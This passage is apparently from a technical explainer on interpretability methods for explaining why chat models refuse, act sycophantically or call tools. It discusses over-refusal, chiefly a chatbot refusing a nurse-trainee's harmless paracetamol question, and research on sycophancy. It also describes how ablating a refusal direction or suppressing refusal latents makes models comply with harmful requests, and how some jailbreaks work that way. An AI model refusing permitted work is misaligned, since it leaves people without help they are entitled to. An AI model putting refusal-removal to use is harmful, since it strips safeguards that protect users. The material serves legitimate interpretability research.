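where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The latent's score is its rate before refusals minus its rate before answers,

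$$\Delta_i = p_i(S_{\text{refused}}) - p_i(S_{\text{answered}}).$$

Suppose the nursing instructor collects 50 refused and 50 answered medical questions and counts the questions on which each of four latents is active.

| Latent | Refused | Answered | $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 48 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Drug dosages | 45 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Danger | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |

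The apology latent ranks first but is the least informative to the instructor, since a model that is about to refuse is usually about to apologize. The danger latent ranks last because it is always active, even though its average strength is 4 before refusals and 1 before answers. Ranking by average strength would detect this difference, but a few extreme values can dominate an average.

Small samples also produce large differences by chance. If 1,000 irrelevant latents each fire independently on a fifth of all prompts, the largest difference in firing rate between two sets of 50 prompts will be about 0.26. Other latents will differ for reasons that have little to do with the behavior. When Der and colleagues contrasted responses with and without a habit of citing statistics, one of the top latents was about "mixed safety refusals".

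A second rule looks for latents that point the same way as a known direction $\mathbf{r}$, usually the difference-in-means direction:

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|}.$$

This score ignores how often a latent is active, so a latent that rarely fires can still rank highly. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules by suppressing the latents each one picked. The similarity rule found latents with a strong effect on refusal in a Llama model but not in Gemma 2 2B, probably because its picks clustered around the layer that supplied the direction. Suppressing the latents picked by difference in activation did more damage, cutting Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62% to 23%, so that rule had evidently chosen latents the model needs for other tasks.

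The third rule trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict refusal from the latents and ranks them by their weights. If $z_{n,i}$ is the standardized strength of latent $i$ on prompt $n$, and $b_n$ is 1 for a refusal, a sparse probe minimizes

$$-\sum_n \log \Pr(b_n\mid \mathbf{z}_n) + \alpha\sum_i|\beta_i|, \qquad \Pr(b_n=1\mid\mathbf{z}_n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i z_{n,i})}}.$$

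The penalty $\alpha$ sets most weights $\beta_i$ to zero. If latents for overdoses and self-harm nearly always fire together, the probe may put all the weight on one, and the auditor won't see the other. The weights also change with the number of latents in the probe. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) therefore fits probes to the 16 to 256 latents with the largest mean differences and ranks each latent by its median position across the fits.

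Finally, an auditor can search the latents' labels. Templeton and colleagues mostly gave the model one relevant prompt and read the labels of the most active latents. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

Searching for features by label depends on the quality of the labels. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important latents in Neuronpedia, a public database, and found activation records for only one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labeled as relating to web development that did not activate on text written to fit that label, but did respond to the programming language Dart. One of the refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues found in Llama is labeled "references to advertising and promotional content", so a search for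 "refusal" would miss it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses labels only as reading aids, which seems reasonable.

All four rules can select latents that correlate with the behavior only by accident of the sample. If most of the refusals are in Swahili, for example, a latent for Swahili might rank first. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of latents in multiple-choice questions, screens for a similar problem by checking whether a latent just follows the letter of the answer option. It then intervenes on the candidates to test their effect.

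### A shared core and a tail

Joad and colleagues applied the firing-rate rule to many kinds of refusal. They sorted prompts from four benchmarks into 11 groups, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests with missing information, tasks the model cannot do and questions that treat it as a person. They ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, took the activation at the token just before its answer, and encoded it with a public SAE of 16,384 latents. For each group, the refused pool held prompts that called for a refusal and got one. The answered pool held benign prompts that the model answered.

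They then listed the 1,000 latents with the largest $\Delta_i$ for each group. They report that 878, 893 and 882 latents appear in all 11 lists at the three layers they examined, about 5% of the dictionary, and call these a shared core of refusal latents. These counts conflict with the paper's own pairwise comparisons. At the first layer, two lists have only 787 latents in common, so at most 787 can be in all 11. The same reasoning limits the core to 767 and 731 latents at the other two layers. Even so, the core could fill about three quarters of each list.

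The number of other latents varies by group. At the last of the three layers, 106 latents appear only in the list for incomplete requests, compared with 6 that appear only in the list for hate speech. GPT-4 labeled the highest-ranked latents, giving those that recurred across groups labels such as "harmful content requests" and "impossible knowledge requests". It gave the others narrower labels, such as "crime how-to requests" and, for tasks the model cannot do, "unsupported media requests". The labels depended on which examples GPT-4 saw. It linked latent 550 to harmful public messages when it saw prompts from all the benchmarks, but to unsupported types of media when it saw only requests beyond the model's abilities.

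Some of the overlap may come from the method. Ten of the 11 groups drew their benign prompts from the same benchmark, so a latent that is rare in those prompts is more likely to make all ten lists. A list of 1,000 may also be too long. If fewer than 1,000 latents fire more often before refusals, the rest of the list is filled with latents whose difference is zero, and a ranking that breaks ties by index number would add many of the same ones to every list.

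The choice of pools is a bigger problem for the instructor. All the refused prompts called for a refusal and all the answered ones were benign, so the rule is as likely to find latents for harmful requests as latents for refusing. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from benign prompts alone, by subtracting the mean for answered prompts from the mean for refused prompts. Its cosine similarity to their main refusal direction was only about 0.10, so an unjustified refusal, such as the one about paracetamol, may involve quite different latents. The group named "over-refusal" doesn't help either, because its refused prompts came from the unsafe prompts in a benchmark for studying over-refusal.

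The researchers tested the top latents by steering Gemma with the average direction of each group's ten best latents while it answered 200 prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Depending on the group, steering raised refusals to 71–100% of the harmful prompts and 65–100% of the benign ones. Steering with randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

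Difference-in-means directions from the 11 groups had similar effects on how often the model refused, but the wording of the refusals differed. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, it cited its own limitations every time it refused a harmful request. With the direction from inappropriate topics, it cited safety or ethics every time. The difference was smaller in a Llama model, where both directions most often produced refusals about safety.

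These results suggest that a dictionary trained only on refusals would keep the tail but lose any core latent that is equally active before every refusal, because the decoder bias would absorb it. The dictionary should therefore be able to sort refusals by topic and style. It might also keep some of the core, since a latent can fire more often before refusals without firing before all of them. It would be less useful for explaining why the model refused at all, because latents from every group raised the refusal rate in much the same way. A general dictionary already provides the core and a labeled tail, so training a new one is worthwhile only if it reveals finer distinctions within the tail.

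### Harm latents and refusal latents

The core may combine recognition of harm with preparation of the refusal, since both are more active on harmful prompts that the model refuses. Yeo and colleagues tried to separate them in Gemma 2 2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they first narrowed the dictionary to latents similar to the refusal direction, then kept those with the largest estimated contribution to the refusal. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven categories. They called these refusal latents and treated the category-specific ones as harm latents.

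In every category, suppressing the refusal latents reduced refusals more than suppressing the harm latents did, even when the harm latents came from that category. In Llama, suppressing harm latents alone had little effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the refusal latents depend on the harm latents. They suppressed the harm latents and measured the refusal latents at the template tokens before the answer. They used the probability that the answer would start with "I", as in "I cannot", as a rough measure of refusal.

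| Model | Latents suppressed | Drop in refusal latents | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

The random sets were 100 times larger than the sets of harm latents, which makes the comparison more convincing. But about half of the refusal latents' activity remained, so either they also respond to something else or the small sets missed some harm latents. The intervention also pushed latent strengths below zero, which is a larger change than switching the latents off.

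The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less certain than the dependence between the two sets of latents. A latent for harm in general would appear in all seven categories, so it would count as a refusal latent under this definition. The refusal latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with the refusal direction, only slightly higher than the harm latents' 0.19. Yeo and colleagues also found latents for "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences" in several categories, and suggest there may be intermediate steps between harm and refusal.

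This two-step account is a plausible explanation that the instructor could test. Yeo and colleagues mention a latent for risky behavior that responded to the word "overdosing". The word "overdose" in the paracetamol question might activate a similar latent, which would then raise the refusal latents at the decision point. A dictionary for the decision point alone could show the refusal latents but miss the earlier latent that raised them. With general dictionaries that cover all positions and several layers, the instructor could look for both. But Yeo and colleagues selected their latents on harmful requests, and a harmless medical question may not lead to refusal in the same way.

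### Many aligned latents, one opening word

A latent can rank highly under several rules without having the effect its label suggests. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies refusals caused by missing knowledge. Given 784 factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147, nearly always opening with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei trained a probe on the activations before the answer to separate refusals from wrong answers, then used a public SAE with 32,768 latents to see what the probe's direction contained.

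He ranked the latents in three ways: by how strongly each activated when the SAE encoded the direction, by how similar its decoder direction was to that direction, and by the difference in its activation between refusals and wrong answers. Many of the top latents related to a formal or deferential tone, such as hedging, official language, polite requests and apologies. Only latent 2191, which promotes the word "As", was in the top eight of all three rankings.

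| Latent | Active before refusals | Active before wrong answers | $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4314, hedging | 82% | 12% | 0.70 |
| 17077, official language | 97% | 40% | 0.57 |
| 2191, "As" | 100% | 49% | 0.51 |

The firing-rate rule would have ranked latent 2191 below the other two. Yet when Kazei added its direction before the answers to 30 questions the model had got wrong, the most likely first token became a typical refusal opening for all 30, up from none. The latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to 0.25 with the probe's, depending on which questions he used to fit the probe.

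An apology latent was active before 97% of refusals and ranked in the top twenty in all three rankings. In 60 runs, adding its direction never produced an answer that opened with "Sorry". Eight of the answers became refusals, but all eight opened with "There". So the latent can influence the answer, though not in the way its label suggests. Kazei concludes that latent 2191 alone is responsible for the tested effect on the opening word, but acknowledges that his account of the other latents is correlational.

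Even latent 2191 only partly explains refusal. After the intervention, only about 30% of the responses were refusals, while the rest began with "As of 2024" or something similar and then answered the question. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, led to refusals in 37% of cases. The latent seems to control the opening word, after which the model continues as it usually would. Measuring only the first word would therefore have overestimated the latent's effect on refusal.

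*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* chose a latent by testing which one steered refusals best. The candidates were latents active on at least five tokens of a single refusal that the researchers wrote. In Qwen3-4B, steering with the chosen latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one benchmark from 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. Because the search uses activations from the refusal's own text, it can easily find latents for the wording of refusals and miss the reasons for them. The control also raises doubts, because steering with a random latent reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to 2%, and the researchers say it disrupted the model indiscriminately. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so garbled text would count as compliance.

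### Sycophancy and the "bad neurons"

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used probe weights to decide which parts of a model to retrain against sycophancy. They had Gemini answer pairs of questions, one neutral and one that pressed a false belief on the assistant. They ran the questions and answers through Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, took each latent's highest strength over the text and trained a probe to separate sycophantic examples from the others. The SAE's decoder then converted the probe's weights into scores for individual "neurons". The researchers selected about 3% of these and retrained only the weights attached to them. (What they call neurons are coordinates of the vectors that enter and leave the MLP blocks, which differ from the hidden units described earlier.)

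For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with a probe trained on raw activations. In three of their tests, the model chooses between a sycophantic and a neutral answer, and the table gives the share of sycophantic choices.

| Model | Questions about | Before | Retrained, SAE probe | Retrained, raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Language processing | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 54% |
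| 2B | Politics | 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 9B | Language processing | 99% | 83% | 80% |
| 9B | Philosophy | 99% | 61% | 70% |
| 9B | Politics | 74% | 86% | 92% |

Sycophancy on political questions rose in both models, although according to the paper's text it fell on all three tests. The falls to 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random would score the same. The SAE probe did better than the raw probe in most of these comparisons, but in both models its scores on a separate test of whether the model accepts delusional statements were worse than before retraining.

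One passage reports accuracies of 93 to 100% for the SAE probe and 100% for the probe on raw activations, while another reports about 80% and 60%. It is also unclear what the probe detected. In the printed example, the sycophantic prompt cites a unanimous expert panel and the neutral prompt does not. A latent for such appeals would get a large weight even if Gemma always resisted them. Gemini also wrote the answers, so the latents describe Gemma's state while processing sycophantic text, which may differ from its state just before it agrees with a user.

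### When the dictionary lacks the concept

With a general dictionary, an auditor can use the same latents to study refusals, sycophancy and tool calls. For example, one "danger" latent might be active before both a refusal and an unnecessary lookup in a drug database, whereas two behavior-conditioned dictionaries would each have their own version of it. The auditor can also check where the latent is active in news articles or cooking recipes, since the SAE learned it from a broad mix of text.

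But no rule can select a concept that the dictionary lacks. Kazei searched all 32,768 latents for a marker of confabulation (a confident wrong answer) and found nothing comparable to latent 2191. The latent that best separated wrong answers from correct ones responded to words about awards. It was active on 22% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones, apparently because the model was bad at questions about old film prizes. Some latent always ranks first, so an auditor expecting to find a confabulation latent might have accepted this one. The SAE explained only about half of the variance in these activations, so a confabulation marker could be in the other half.

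A useful check is to rebuild the behavior's direction $\mathbf{r}$ from the chosen latents alone, as in the earlier comparison of chat and web-text dictionaries. If the result points in a very different direction from $\mathbf{r}$, the selection or the dictionary is missing something important. In a similar check, Joad and colleagues rebuilt each prompt's refusal component from its top latents and found average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the group's direction. The SAE's training text also affects the similarity. Yeo and colleagues measured 0.86 with an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma, and 0.98 after fine-tuning the SAE on chats.

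The selected latents can match $\mathbf{r}$ almost perfectly and still miss an unusual cause of refusal. If a cause appears in only one refusal in a hundred, averaging shrinks its contribution to a hundredth of its usual size, so omitting it barely lowers the similarity. The instructor, who has one puzzling refusal, should also check how well the dictionary reconstructs the activation from that refusal.

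## Comparing activations with and without the behavior

If the dictionary reconstructs that activation badly, the instructor can set it aside and compare refusals with answers directly. The simplest comparison subtracts one average from another. Let $S_1$ be a set of decision-point activations that precede refusals, and $S_0$ a set from the same layer and position that precede answers. The difference-in-means direction is

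$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in S_k}\mathbf{x}.$$

Comparing activations with and without the behavior takes no training and little data. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find a direction that controls refusals in each of three models. But the comparison shows only that activations on the two sets of prompts differ along that direction, and finding out what the direction represents takes separate work.

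### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first tracks refusal and the second tracks how much the question concerns drugs. The instructor has two refused questions, with activations $(7,4)$ and $(9,4)$, and two answered ones, with activations $(2,0)$ and $(4,4)$. The averages are $(8,4)$ and $(3,2)$, so their difference is $\mathbf{r} = (5,2)$.

The instructor wants the 5. The 2 appears only because both refused questions concern drugs and one of the answered questions doesn't. Replacing that question with a drug question at $(2,4)$ would give $\mathbf{r} = (5,0)$.

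Steering with the original direction adds $\alpha\mathbf{r}$ to an activation. With $\alpha = 1$, the activation for the answered drug question moves from $(4,4)$ to $(9,6)$. It now looks like the activation for a refusal, but it also has a higher drug value than any real question in the example. If the model then refuses, the instructor can't tell which of the two changes caused it.

Contrastive activation addition deals with this by pairing the examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took most of their multiple-choice questions from existing evaluation datasets and had GPT-4 generate the ones on refusal and hallucination. Each question has one answer that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. The researchers ran each question twice, ending once with each answer letter, and averaged the differences:

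$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathbf{x}(p_i,c_i^{+}) - \mathbf{x}(p_i,c_i^{-})\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the question, $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the two letters, and $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at the letter. Pairing helps because every question appears once on each side, so whatever depends only on the question cancels. Averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the two averages.

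Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the letter is A or B. This difference cancels out of the vector only if the sycophantic answer is A in half of the pairs. If it were A in 70% of them, the vector would contain 0.4 times the difference between the activations for "A" and "B".

They steered by adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing option on 50 held-out questions from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. The sycophancy vector was less reliable on the same test. Subtracting it lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

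The researchers supplied both letters, so these vectors come from activations recorded after the model had read an answer. The model's state at that point may differ from its state just before choosing one.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues made the difference in means a standard tool for studying refusals in 2024. In 13 open chat models, they found a single direction whose removal stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and whose addition made them refuse harmless ones. To remove it, they subtracted each activation's component along $\mathbf{r}$:

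$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

Their two sets again consisted of harmful and harmless instructions rather than refusals and answers. This matters little for controlling the model, but it matters a good deal for the instructor because the instructor's question was harmless.

Later work changed the picture in several ways. One correction concerns the value that stands for "no refusal". The formula above sets the component along $\mathbf{r}$ to zero, but answered questions don't usually sit at zero. In the worked example, it moves the average refusal from $(8,4)$ to about $(-0.3,0.7)$, well past the average answer at $(3,2)$. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, replace the component with the one that answers typically have, and then add as much of $\mathbf{r}$ as they want:

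$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}\,\mathbf{r} + \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}\,\mathbf{r} + \alpha\mathbf{r}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the average refusal is at $(3,2)$. In one recurrent language model, the uncorrected removal produced strings of numbers and word fragments, while the corrected version produced coherent text. The correction also gives $\alpha$ a more consistent effect across prompts. At both $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, Llama 3 8B refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate, whereas with plain addition the result depended on the prompt.

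Other researchers questioned whether refusal has only one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, which they read at the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, which they read at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, so the model complies while still representing the request as harmful. The paracetamol refusal could be the reverse, a refusal without a judgment of harm, and the instructor could check by measuring both directions.

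Joad and colleagues compared the directions from their 11 groups of refusals. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to one another than to the directions for refusals over missing information or missing abilities. These differences don't show up in steering, where the directions produce similar refusal rates.

### One verb and a tool call

Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject, tone and vocabulary, so no refusal study fully separates refusal from these other differences. The best-controlled comparison so far concerns tool calls. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks and a tool for writing files. When this model calls a tool, its first output token is a special marker, so they could read the decision from that token alone.

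They found that changing one verb in the request could change whether the model called the tool. The model tended to call it if the request began with "write", "save", "add", "build" or "complete", and to reply in text if it began with "discuss", "explore", "inspect", "review" or "study". They built 500 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the verb, using 300 for analysis and holding out 200. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the pairs can be used to study how the verb changes the decision, but not how often.

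To find where the decision to call the tool forms, they used activation patching. They copied the activation at one layer and position from the "write" version into the "discuss" version and checked whether the model now called the tool. The patch produced a tool call only at the verb in early layers and only at the last position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last position produced a tool call on every held-out prompt.

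The tool-call vector is the average activation difference at layer 24 over the 300 analysis pairs. Before any intervention, the marker's average score was 32.3 on "write"-type prompts and 25.1 on "discuss"-type prompts. Adding the vector on "discuss"-type prompts raised their score to 32.5, and subtracting it on "write"-type prompts lowered theirs to 24.8. These interventions nearly swapped the two groups' average scores and reversed every decision about whether to call the tool. In a separate control at the same layer, random vectors of equal length caused tool calls on 18.7% of the "discuss"-type prompts, so some of those decisions were easy to change.

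The researchers then tried the same direction in other settings.

| Setting | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Requests without an action verb | 93.1% | not tested |
| Long multi-turn tasks | 36.7% | 70.0% |

For the other tools, they kept the vector's direction but adjusted its length to each domain. The requests without an action verb included questions of the form "Is it true that…?", which only imply that a tool would help.

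The long tasks came from a customer-service benchmark, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 available tools. Random vectors changed at most 1.5% of the decisions there, so even the 36.7% is a real effect. But the model still made most of its calls after the subtraction, so either something besides this component was causing them, or the same subtraction was too small for a context that favored calling more strongly.

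The results also varied between models. Subtracting the vector suppressed 97% of calls in Qwen3-14B, while adding it induced calls only 7.5% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B, even though that model's vector came from conversations in the same benchmark. Gong and colleagues measured only whether a call began, so an induced call counted even if it used the wrong tool or made no sense.

Even in this clean design, the meaning of the contrast depends on the rest of the prompt. The verb "review" led to a call 4% of the time with the file-writing tool, but every time with a tool for submitting reviews. The vector separates requests that the available tool can carry out from requests that it can't, which is more specific than "doing" versus "discussing".

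### A default that some requests suppress

A difference between two averages doesn't show which side caused it. "Write" might push the model toward a call, or "discuss" might push it away, and the subtraction would come out the same. If the model starts from a tendency $d$ and one verb changes it by $s$, then

$$(d+s)-d = d-(d-s) = s.$$

Deciding between the two requires a neutral case. Gong and colleagues used verbs such as "consider", "handle" and "process", and varied which parts of the standard instructions the prompt contained.

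| Instructions in the prompt | Call probability, neutral verb | Call probability, "discuss"-type verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and call format | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and call format | 95% | 41% |
| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role and tool description | near 0 | near 0 |

So the model already tends to call the tool when nobody has clearly asked it to, and this tendency comes from the part of the prompt that explains how to format a call. The tool description makes the tendency depend on the request. The request must also contain a task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls. The word "write" has little effect on the tendency, while "discuss" suppresses it.

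The researchers used transcoders to look for the suppression inside the model. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In layers 20 to 23, where most of the tool-call vector forms, features more active on "discuss"-type prompts (suppressors) contributed nearly twice as much to the difference as features more active on "write"-type prompts. One suppressor promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". Switching off the five strongest suppressors raised calls on "discuss"-type prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random suppressors from the same layers gave 2.5%. The same imbalance appeared in all seven models they tested.

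A broader swap replaced all the MLP outputs in those four layers on "discuss"-type prompts with the outputs from the "write" versions, which raised the tool-call rate from 3% to 95%. The reverse swap lowered the rate on "write"-type prompts only from 100% to 93%. Removing the suppression was enough to restore calls, but adding it rarely stopped them, so these MLP blocks can't be the whole mechanism.

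This is awkward for a behavior-conditioned dictionary. Suppose a suppressing feature is present in 20% of prompts and lowers the chance of a call from 90% to 2%. Its share among the prompts that lead to calls is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.02}{0.2\times 0.02 + 0.8\times 0.9} \approx 0.6\%.$$

A dictionary trained only on tool calls would tend to miss the feature that best explains whether the model calls a tool, because it is the feature's absence that explains a call. The feature would occur about 36 times less often in that dictionary's training data than in the data for one trained on all the prompts, and the gain from giving it a latent would shrink in proportion. The feature's share among text replies is 71%, so any comparison of tool calls with text replies would find it immediately. However, its score under the firing-rate rule would be large and negative, so an auditor who reads only the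 top of the ranking would still overlook it.

Nobody has tested this on an actual dictionary, and the loss may be only partial. Gong and colleagues describe the suppressors as less active on "write"-type prompts, so some of them may still appear in the training data at low strength.

Refusals could have the same structure. If the chatbot usually answers dosage questions from people who say they are nurses, a feature for professional context will be rare among refusals. The best explanation of the paracetamol refusal might be that the student didn't mention her course, which can't appear in a list of active latents.

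### Where the refusal direction comes from

The tool-call study traced its vector back to particular MLP blocks. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) did something similar for refusals in four models in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. For each model, they chose the layer where removing the refusal direction worked best, then removed the direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks before that layer. They dropped blocks from this set one at a time as long as the effect persisted.

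Between 28 and 48% of the upstream blocks were enough to retain 88 to 101% of the effect, measured as the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response. The selection was 13 of 27 blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 11 of 39 in Qwen3-4B. Each block contains many attention heads or thousands of neurons, so the selection is coarse, but it was precise enough to reduce side effects. Removing the direction from every upstream block lowered Phi-4-Mini's score on a test of general knowledge by 22 points, while a version limited to the selected blocks and about half of the vector's coordinates lowered it by 2 points.

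Together, the selected blocks rebuild only 50 to 63% of the direction. The largest contributions come from attention blocks, which fits the earlier point that content can reach the last template token only through attention. Two of the MLP blocks in Qwen3-4B write against the refusal direction. Steering only the unselected blocks had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi-4-Mini, but 17.8% of harmful prompts still got a harmful response in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so those two models evidently have some redundancy.

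Cheng and colleagues traced how steering with the refusal direction affects later layers. They found that 8 to 11% of the connections between blocks recovered 85% of the effect. In two of the models, they repeated this with two other refusal vectors, one trained to make refusal text more likely and one trained on pairs of contrasting responses. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% or more of their connections overlapped, and each vector steered well when its effect was restricted to the connections found for another.

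A vector can therefore control refusals without being the one direction the model uses for them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this point about steering vectors in general in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. To a first approximation, adding $\mathbf{v}$ changes the output by $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$ for some nonzero vector $\mathbf{v}_0$, then adding $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0$ has the same effect as adding $\mathbf{v}$, so no test of the output can distinguish them.

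Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. For traits such as formality and politeness, they added random vectors of length 1 to the steering vector and saw little change, which is unsurprising if the steering vector is much longer. They also compared the difference in means with the direction of greatest variance. For sentiment in Llama, the two were more than 120 degrees apart and still had similar effects, but this would also happen if both vectors did very little.

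Gong and colleagues have better evidence that the model uses their direction. After the MLP swap raised the call rate to 95%, they restored only the activation's original component along the tool-call vector at layer 24, and the rate fell to zero. When they instead restored everything except that component, the call rate was 99.5%.

### From a difference to a reason

The difference in means is useful as an explanation because it captures what separates refusals from answers, which a dictionary trained on refusals absorbs into its bias term. But it also captures any differences between the two sets that are unrelated to refusing.

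In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much an uneven mix of topics can distort steering vectors. They computed vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average over all concepts from each concept's own average, first with the natural mix of topics and then with about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. The skewed vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and their steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

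That repair requires knowing the confound, but Xenos and colleagues also propose one that doesn't. For each concept, they find directions along which its own examples vary a lot and the examples of other concepts vary little, and keep only the part of the difference that lies in those directions. This reached 0.543 on the skewed data without any topic labels. However, it could also discard a real cause of the behavior. For example, the presence of the word "overdose" might help cause refusals but vary just as much among answered questions.

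The behavior can also be confounded with a label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on one answer, subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes gives roughly the difference between the answers, and the resulting vector just pushes the model toward one of them. One remedy is to balance the successes and failures by answer. If refusals are mostly in Swahili, balancing by language would help in the same way.

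Matched pairs are the more thorough remedy. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behavior, with a shared template and only the behavior expressed or suppressed. When matched cases aren't available, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the cases with the behavior. That doesn't help with confounds. If a share $\pi$ of the dataset shows the behavior, then

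$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \big[\pi\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 + (1-\pi)\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\big] = (1-\pi)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0),$$

which is the ordinary difference in means, only shorter.

Even when the examples with and without the behavior are perfectly matched, comparing them gives only one direction. If half the refusals come from a judgment of harm and half from an operator's ban, the average difference points between the two and may describe neither. It helps to sort the refusals first and compute a direction for each kind, as Joad and colleagues did, but the researcher needs to know the kinds in advance. A dictionary trained on refusals would be well suited to finding them.

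Another option is to break the difference vector down by attention head, as Cheng and colleagues did. They multiplied the steering vector by the weights that determine what each head passes on, then looked up which vocabulary words the result promotes. In Gemma 2 2B, one of their trained vectors promoted only fragments of web text and stray foreign words when they read it directly. Passed through individual heads, it promoted "prohibition", "forbidding", "never" and "malignant". The researchers picked these words from the top 20 for each head, so the full lists are messier. The calculation uses only the vector and the weights, so it gives the same words for every question.

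The instructor, however, wants to explain one particular refusal. Projecting its activation onto $\mathbf{r}$ shows only how far it lies toward the refusing side. To learn why it lies there, the instructor can make a matched pair by changing one phrase in the question, for example "counts as an overdose" to "is the maximum safe dose", and keeping the rest. If the model answers the new version, the difference between the two activations is specific to this case rather than an average.

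A single pair is noisy, and other edits might also have produced an answer, so it makes sense to try several edits. The instructor can then encode both versions in each pair with a general dictionary and list the latents that changed. Some of them will only reflect the new wording. A latent can also change a lot without contributing to the refusal if later layers don't use it.

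## Tracing which features contributed to the output

It is hard to guess from a feature's label whether later layers use it. In May 2026, Anthropic described a model that was asked for the color of grass. Two features active on the question seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them most. One fed into later features for naming colors, and suppressing it changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". The other fed into features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. Suppressing it didn't change the answer about grass, but it did change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?"

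The instructor could test the paracetamol refusal in the same way, by setting each latent to its average value and measuring how much less likely the refusal becomes. But each test takes another run of the model, and a large dictionary has millions of latents. Attribution estimates all these effects from a single run and one backward pass that computes gradients.

### From ablation to attribution

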